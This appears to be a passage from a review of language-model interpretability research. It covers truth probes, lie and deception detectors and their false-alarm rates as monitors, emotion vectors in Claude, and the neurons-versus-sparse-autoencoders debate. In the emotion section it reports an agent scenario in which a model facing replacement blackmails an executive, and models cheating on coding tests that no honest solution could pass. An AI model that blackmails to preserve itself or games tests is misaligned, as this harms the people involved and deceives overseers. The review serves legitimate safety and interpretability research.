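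In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied such alternatives with simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Their preferred direction, θ, is the difference between the averages for true and false statements, so it is calculated in the same way as the negation direction. They also trained several kinds of probe on number comparisons alone ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, every kind was more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which shared topic or wording is unlikely to explain.

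A probe trained to detect truth could be detecting probability instead, because true sentences also tend to be likely. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, since the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe to separate likely from unlikely text, using only text that stated no facts. This probe did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes had detected more than probability.

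They then tested whether the models use these directions. They prompted the models to label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE, adding θ to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracting it at the end of true ones. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse for true statements.

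| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large and transfer from cities to Spanish vocabulary, but they depend on how the researcher obtains the direction. In the 13B model, logistic regression on the plain city statements gave a direction that scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

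In the last row, a direction that has nothing to do with facts also changed many of the model's verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) among the Spanish statements they used for this test. The steering results are therefore weaker evidence of specificity than the probing results, which included statements whose truth and probability diverge. The experiment also shows only that the truth direction affects a model's verdict when someone asks for one, not whether it affects what the model asserts in ordinary writing.

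### How far truth directions extend

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four small models and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the scores were nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked the false statement higher. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

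Researchers who study only one layer can mistake a stage of processing for a fixed property of the model. Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models use two directions, a general one for truth and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes this approach as robust across datasets. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction was much stronger than the general one at layer 7. The two were equally strong at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied. In later layers the reversing direction faded and the general one became stronger.

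Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, though, so depth does not explain their result. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. That fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth directions from different datasets line up better in larger models. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested messier statements, and a neural network probe can overfit where a linear one would not.

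Counting is harder for truth probes than negation. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore had some information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on statements about cities, but one trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

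These failures are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions. If a model can't count the German cities, a probe has no correct verdict to find in it. None of the four models has more than 9 billion parameters, so frontier models, which are far better at this kind of reasoning, may well behave differently.

The prompt also affects the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. It also made the arithmetic probes transfer better to facts about cities. Other work that Poulis and colleagues review found that a premise earlier in the text can shift a probe's output, and that training on more than 40 varied datasets helps. The evidence across languages is still limited, as the earlier results for Hinglish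 and Arabic showed.

Language models may develop a truth direction because it helps them predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, because this helped it predict what came next. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. But a model could get much the same benefit from separating what careful writers say from what careless ones say.

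Researchers can read whether a simple factual statement is true from a direction in the middle-layer activations of a reasonably large model, and the model uses that direction when judging statements. The direction generalizes across topics and usually across negation, but not yet to reasoning that takes several steps. The evidence is weakest on whether the direction represents truth specifically; Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

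### What makes an answer a lie?

A perfect truth probe would still not be a deception detector. Suppose someone asks a model whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged.

| Case | The model's text | Contradicts its belief? | Aims to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "Yes, it was staged," to win over a user who thinks so | Yes | Yes |
| Error | "Yes, it was staged," after training on bad sources | No | No |
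| Role-play | "Yes, it was staged," after the user asks it to play a conspiracy theorist | Yes | No |
| Text about lying | A summary of a novel in which officials fake a landing | No | No |
| Misleading truth | "Many people have doubts about the footage," to win over the same user | No | Yes |

A researcher can't tell how to label the first three answers from their wording, as with the host's remark about the last train. *Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that earlier honesty tests often mixed up the first two rows, counting a model's ignorance as deception.

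Any detector that looks only for falsehood, such as a truth probe, would miss the case in the last row even if it worked as intended. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer a practical way to determine what a model believes. They ask it each question five times under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which gives it no incentive to lie. If its answers consistently match the established facts, those answers count as the model's "default belief", and any later answer that contradicts them counts as a lie. This separates lies from errors quite well, but it works only for questions that people can already answer, and it leaves out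 cases where the model has a mistaken belief and lies about it.

Their definition also counts role-play as lying. They acknowledge that answers given in character are not clear examples of deception, and defend the choice on safety grounds, since a user may read the same false content either way. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to flag falsehoods, but a successful probe would have shown only that an answer contradicted the model's default belief, not that the model intended to mislead.

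### Deception probes under test

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception in general, not only direct lies. According to von Klinski and colleagues, Kretschmar and colleagues later evaluated these probes and found that they can fail to generalise.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, which differed mainly in their training data. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from *1984*.

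In this form, the instructions alone reveal the label, because every false answer follows an instruction to play a character. Several earlier probes were trained on data with the same flaw. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both the true and the false answer after instructions to play the same character. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this version.

To find out what the probes had learned, they built three sets of examples in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

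- In the first, a scoring rule rewards wrong answers and the prompt gives several examples, so a false answer becomes more likely than a true one.
- In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes something false (Nora thinks that 7 × 6 = 13), but the instructions leave open whether she will say so.
- In the third, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

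All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many had largely learned to detect whether an answer was likely or whether it followed instructions. This is an especially damaging case of the specificity problem, because when a model lies on instruction, its text is false, is likely and follows instructions all at once.

A new probe from the same researchers passed all three tests and did best on the characters. They trained it on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, which suggests that better training data can solve much of the problem. But they designed that data with these alternatives in mind, so the probe may still track other alternatives.

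*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results on generality. A probe built on Qwen, a family of open models, detected deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. To compare models with different internal dimensions, the study described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference texts. The probe also worked when the training and test data used different ways of getting a model to deceive. It worked across languages too, and differences in prompt length did not explain that result. These results are good evidence of a shared signal, but one way of eliciting deception was role-play, so the signal may partly reflect being asked to say false things.

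Detecting deception in realistic work is harder than ranking deceptive examples above neutral ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of Gemini models acting as agents. The probe for falsification had a ranking score of 0.979. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. A wider detector, which also covered concealment and equivocation, detected 35.9% at the 2% threshold.

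If 100 deceptive transcripts were mixed with honest ones containing 100,000 neutral turns, the falsification probe at the 2% setting would catch about 57 of the 100 and raise 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. At the stricter setting, it would catch 19 and raise 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% would be correct. The stricter setting would therefore make each alarm less reliable. Such a monitor might help people decide which transcripts to read first, but its alarms would be too unreliable to act on alone.

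The probe in *AgentDecept* used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts, not from Gemini. It therefore detected deception as a reader might recognise it from the text. That could be useful for auditing, but the probe could not have measured an intention to deceive inside Gemini.

Researchers can often detect something related to deception inside a model, and some of what they detect carries over between models and prompts. These results don't show that a model uses the direction a probe finds when it deceives. It is also uncertain whether most existing probes detect deception specifically. Better benchmarks will have limited value without a way to establish what a model believes and intends.

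### Finding directions for emotions

Emotion is comparatively easy to label, because a storyteller can decide what a character feels. The usual risk is that the story names the emotion. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier claims about "emotion circuits" all rested on texts with explicit keywords, so the circuits might detect only a word such as "devastated". At least two studies avoid this problem. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* used input texts with no emotion words, and Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms from their stories.

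Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in neutral dialogues. The model wrote the stories, so the labels depend on how it portrays each emotion, although the researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check them.

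The vectors responded to situations as well as to vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote, "I feel really great right now", and reported having taken some Tylenol. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers. The user's emotional words and cheerful tone stayed the same, so they can't explain the increase. The vector seems to have reflected how dangerous the situation was.

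The arrangement of the vectors resembles human judgements. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the main axis of variation correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and the second correlated with intensity at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because simple word embeddings might show a similar pattern.

### Whose emotion is it?

The researchers next generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant felt different emotions, and computed separate vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns. The vectors for the speaker's own emotion were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vectors for the other party's emotion also matched across the two roles, but they were almost at right angles to the first set. Relabeling the parties "Person 1" and "Person 2" changed the results little. The original vectors,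 which came from stories about fictional characters, were closest to those for the current speaker's emotion.

The model distinguishes between the person speaking and the person listening, but the researchers found no direction specific to Claude's own emotions, though their methods may have missed one.

The vectors also track only the emotion relevant to the next few words. A character's emotion can disappear from the activations and return when the text mentions that character again. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training another probe on dialogues where people hid their feelings or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions and was right 39% to 83% of the time on new dialogues of the same kinds, compared with 6.7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so its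 accuracy on the dialogues may not show that the model has a lasting emotional state.

### What steering does to behaviour

The strongest evidence about emotion comes from interventions. In one scenario, Claude acts as an email assistant called Alex, which learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The experiment used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. The researchers added or subtracted vectors scaled to 5% of the typical length of an activation.

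| Intervention | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

The same vectors affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As steering with the "desperate" vector went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. On one task, adding "desperate" made the model cheat every time without any clear sign of emotion in its writing, so a person reading the transcript would have missed the cause.

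Milder behaviour also changed. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to compute a chess-style rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users or give in to them, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher.

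Adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail. Adding a small amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a large amount reduced it, apparently because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. These effects resemble what the emotions do in people, and some of them are evidence against the simpler explanation that the vectors only make the model more positive or negative about everything.

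The vectors may still be less specific than their names suggest. The "desperate" vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and its activation rose in a coding session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. Comparing it with "happy" and "sad" does not distinguish desperation from urgency or from having few options left. Varying the deadline and the hopelessness of the situation independently would help to separate them.

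Even so, emotion meets the four requirements better than deception does. The emotion vectors can be read even when the text contains no emotion keywords, they have large effects on behaviour, and they apply to users, fictional characters and the assistant. The detailed evidence comes from one model, although the earlier results for Llama 3.1 are consistent with it.

### Why none of this establishes feeling

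Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that representations of an emotion concept lead the model to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They say this does not imply subjective experience.

The experiments could not show whether the model has experiences, because the results would have been the same either way. Suppose one observer thinks that the assistant feels desperate, and another thinks that the model only computes what a desperate character would do next. Both expect more blackmail when the researchers add the "desperate" vector, so the result doesn't favor either view. It does show that the computation affects the model's behavior.

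It is also hard to treat the vectors as measures of the model's own feelings, because they respond in the same way to anyone's feelings. If an active "sad" vector meant that the model was sad, the model would be sad whenever it read about a grieving stranger. A vector could affect what the model writes without the model feeling the emotion, just as a novelist can work out what a frightened character will do, and write the next chapter accordingly, without being frightened.

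Training Claude as an assistant made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" less active, including when users asked about Anthropic retiring its models. The change was similar on neutral questions, so it is weak evidence that Claude is unhappy about its situation. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the change may come from training the assistant to be less gushing and less defensive.

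Human moods usually persist, whereas these vectors come and go with the text. This difference does not show that models lack emotional experience. A transformer can use attention to look up an earlier emotion when needed, so it may not have to keep one continuously active, and nobody knows whether experience would require a continuously active state.

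## Are neurons or learned features the right units?

The emotion vectors came from stories sorted by emotion, so the researchers had chosen each concept before they looked for it. Another approach is to divide the model into parts first and then work out what each part represents. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with because the network already has them. Much of the field switched from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders around 2023. In late 2026, two groups argued that neurons had been the better choice, or at least a usable one.

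### Three concepts in two neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). Neurons like this are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

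Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Citations | 0 | 1 |
| HTTP requests | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to Korean text and to HTTP requests, so it looks polysemantic when studied alone. A later layer can still tell the concepts apart by taking the dot product of the activation with each row of the table. An HTTP request produces the activation (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.6 for Korean text, 0.8 for citations and 1 for HTTP requests. The correct concept scores highest here, and also when either of the other concepts appears alone.

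The scheme fails on a Korean article with citations. The two concepts add up to (1, 1), which scores 1 for Korean text, 1 for citations and 1.4 for HTTP requests, even though the article contains no HTTP requests. Superposition therefore works well only if most concepts are absent from most texts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, which required some scheme of this sort.

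Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that people often confuse the two. For example, two neurons could store two concepts along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. A reader commented on the post that a neuron that looks polysemantic may instead represent a single concept the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a neuron that responds both when a gas gets hotter and when two gases mix, and conclude that it responds to two unrelated concepts.

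Training can also favour polysemantic neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different token, and a network with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so the network predicts better when its neuron mixes two unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues also tried to train language models without superposition, even letting only one neuron be active at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

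### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the rows of a table like the one above from activations alone. For an activation h, it computes how active each feature i is, with negative values set to zero:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts wᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

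L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises activity so that only a few features are active at a time, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Neither term depends on what the features mean, but researchers hope that if the network combines a few concepts at a time, the features that minimise the loss will correspond to those concepts.

That hope can fail even when the dictionary is perfect. If b is zero, the correct description of the Korean article's activation, (1, 1), has Korean text and citations both active at 1, with no error and a penalty of 2λ. A wrong description has HTTP requests alone active at 1.4, which reconstructs the activation as (0.84, 1.12), with an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 1.4λ. The correct description has the lower loss when λ is 0.05 (0.10 against 0.11), but the wrong one does when λ is 0.1 (0.18 against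 0.20).

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders learned between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers mostly studied one with 4,096. An annotator scored neurons and features for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neuron that contributed most to this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Turning features up also changed the model's output in predictable ways.

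This was good evidence for features such as Arabic script, which a program could recognise by matching characters. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

### General concepts in large dictionaries

A larger dictionary tends to split a concept into several features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

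This splitting does little harm for a city, since anyone can see that the eleven features belong together. But a deception feature might split into features for spies, excuses and financial fraud, and nobody would know whether they had found them all. If a researcher removed one of them and the model still deceived, the result would look like evidence that the model doesn't use the concept of deception. There is also no single correct dictionary size.

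A general feature can also have gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature that appeared to mark words beginning with S but did not respond to "short". A feature for the word "short" represented that information instead, which lowers the training loss. Let g and s be perpendicular unit vectors for "begins with S" and "short", and let the activation at "short" be g + s. Two separate features would each be active at 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature along g + s would be active at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, and would reconstruct the activation equally well. Training therefore favors a dictionary in which the general feature is inactive whenever a specific feature can represent the same information.

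Anyone can list the words that a spelling feature should activate on, but there is no such list for deception. A deception feature's gaps would probably be in the worst places, on fairly common kinds of lies, because rarer kinds don't get their own features in the dictionary.

Some concepts have no feature in the learned dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* treats this kind of gap as the method's main weakness, because researchers can find plenty of interesting features but can't count on finding one for a concept chosen in advance, such as deception.

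A second training run can also produce a different dictionary. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The design that uses the penalty above was more stable than a newer one, and Bricken and colleagues had found largely the same features in different small models, so the size of the problem depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

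The labels are another source of error, because another language model usually writes them after reading only the examples on which a feature is most active. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences in *AxBench*, a comparison on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts from the features' own labels, which should have given the features an advantage. The detection score below is a ranking score like those for probes, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is higher for text that expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently.

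| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The last two rows suggest that the dictionary usually did contain a feature that could detect the concept, but that the label pointed to a different one. Better selection did not help with steering, where an ordinary prompt beat every vector in the table by a wide margin. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) later reported that choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold. So the feature that responds to a concept is often not the one that produces it. Similarly, the general representation of "antonym" and the representation that drove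 the answer were carried by different attention heads.

A more basic difficulty is that a feature's strength may not measure the amount of one concept, as the equation for ĥ assumes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. These results show that a model's response to a direction at one strength doesn't guarantee its response at another. However, Hewitt built the vectors for this purpose, so they don't show that features in a typical dictionary change their meaning in this way.

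Autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. This may suit deception better than a dictionary built token by token, because an answer can be a lie without any single word showing it.

### The case for returning to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence that drove it away from neurons. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped collect some of that evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Another example, from 2019, seemed to show a car feature stored among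 dog neurons, where later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new versions, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. He then varied the size of the model 300-fold. Neurons in the smaller models covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger models had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, a smaller network should instead mix more unrelated things together.

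This is strong evidence about one family of image models. It also shows that neurons split as a network grows, much as features do when a dictionary grows. But training determines how finely a network divides up cars, whereas a researcher chooses the size of a dictionary.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in most current models multiplies two quantities, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation adds the opposite of the neuron's output vector. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles and counts them separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

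An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that figure and the 90% measure different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in a version of GPT-2, and the explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. This tested how well the explanations predicted activation. The 90% is a judgement about whether the things that activate a pole belong together, and a neuron can pass that test even if no one can predict how strongly it will respond. The models are also years apart, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be read as a measure of progress in understanding.

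In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model predicts text without its weaker neuron activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of what these neurons do therefore depends on their strong activations, so describing a neuron by the examples that activate it most strongly is more reasonable than it had seemed.

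They then asked how many functions each neuron has. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones used it, and they grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. On this definition, two passages with nothing in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing with both.

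Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A model that had read the description judged with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage or whether the passage was random text.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.
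- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because random text is easy to rule out. In corpus A, where the promises come from contracts, a judge who mistook the legal-style neuron for a promise neuron would still predict its behaviour correctly for 990 of the 1,000 sentences. A wrong description is less likely to pass the other two tests. Someone asked to activate the supposed promise neuron might well write "I'll be there at eight", and the neuron's failure to activate would reveal the mistake.

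### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron has an input side and an output side, and earlier work mostly looked at the input side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the output side by translating the neurons' output vectors into the words they promote. They checked the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

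One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is a typical polysemantic neuron when judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which is to add "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it did not mention the name.

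In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes another old objection to using neurons as units.

The 1% figure is narrower than Cammarata's 90% because it covers only what a neuron adds at a given moment. A neuron that added one concept when its activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative would have two roles but never add both concepts at once.

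### What counts as one job?

Much of the disagreement comes down to how researchers count, as three of the neurons in this debate illustrate.

| Neuron | What activates it | What might unify it |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, "cat and car" | Cat faces, fronts of cars | A V shape |
| Llama, "John" | Password cracking, the Gospels | The next word is "John" |
| "Do it yourself" | The letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself" | Each use grew out of the one before |

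The third example is one of Cammarata's. He argues that most apparent polysemanticity arises this way, as a neuron comes to respond during training to something adjacent to what it already detects. "Do it yourself" does not contain the letters "iy", so anyone who had not watched the neuron develop would find two unrelated patterns instead of one.

*NeuronScope* (2026), which appeared nine months before Cammarata's essay, takes the opposing view that many neurons respond to several distinct, often unrelated patterns, and that forcing a single description on them produces vague labels. Both accounts could be true of the "do it yourself" neuron. Its history is continuous, but anyone building a monitor on it would still need to know that it responds to a spelling as well as to home repairs.

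Cammarata notes that his figure depends on what one treats as "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. In small samples, counting only strong activations raises the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures to about 97%. He does not think a single score matters much, and included one because early readers wanted a number.

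An ingenious reader can find something in common between almost any two texts. Annotators found patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in its neurons, so a convincing explanation of a neuron is weak evidence by itself. Checking for growth during training and success on new text gives better evidence, because either check could show that the explanation is wrong.

Several researchers were unconvinced by the October essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings were understood. The companion paper came out three weeks after these reactions and addresses part of Potts's complaint. It addresses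 Hilton's less well, because a model's parts can be legible while almost nobody understands what they do together.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) independently checked the claim about sparsity. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose in every model family that doesn't use mixture-of-experts.

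| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, rather than 7.8%. If all the neurons had been selected from a single pool, 12% would have been enough.

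In two other mixture-of-experts models, part of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons have less variety to respond to. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. All these results also depend on the sample of text, as testingthewaters objected.

Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than meeting the demanding standard of keeping nearly all of a model's predictions intact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features and built circuits from them. Still, even if 90% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model had one clear job, a full account of a single token would involve 286,000 neurons, and nearly 29,000 of them would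 not have one clear job. The group behind inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim with a labelling study.

### From legible neurons to abstract judgements

The neurons discussed in this debate mostly stand for words, names and topics. The two uses of the "John" neuron, for example, share a word, whereas instances of a higher-order concept such as deception share no fixed wording. Researchers can therefore understand neurons of this kind and still know nothing about how a model represents deception.

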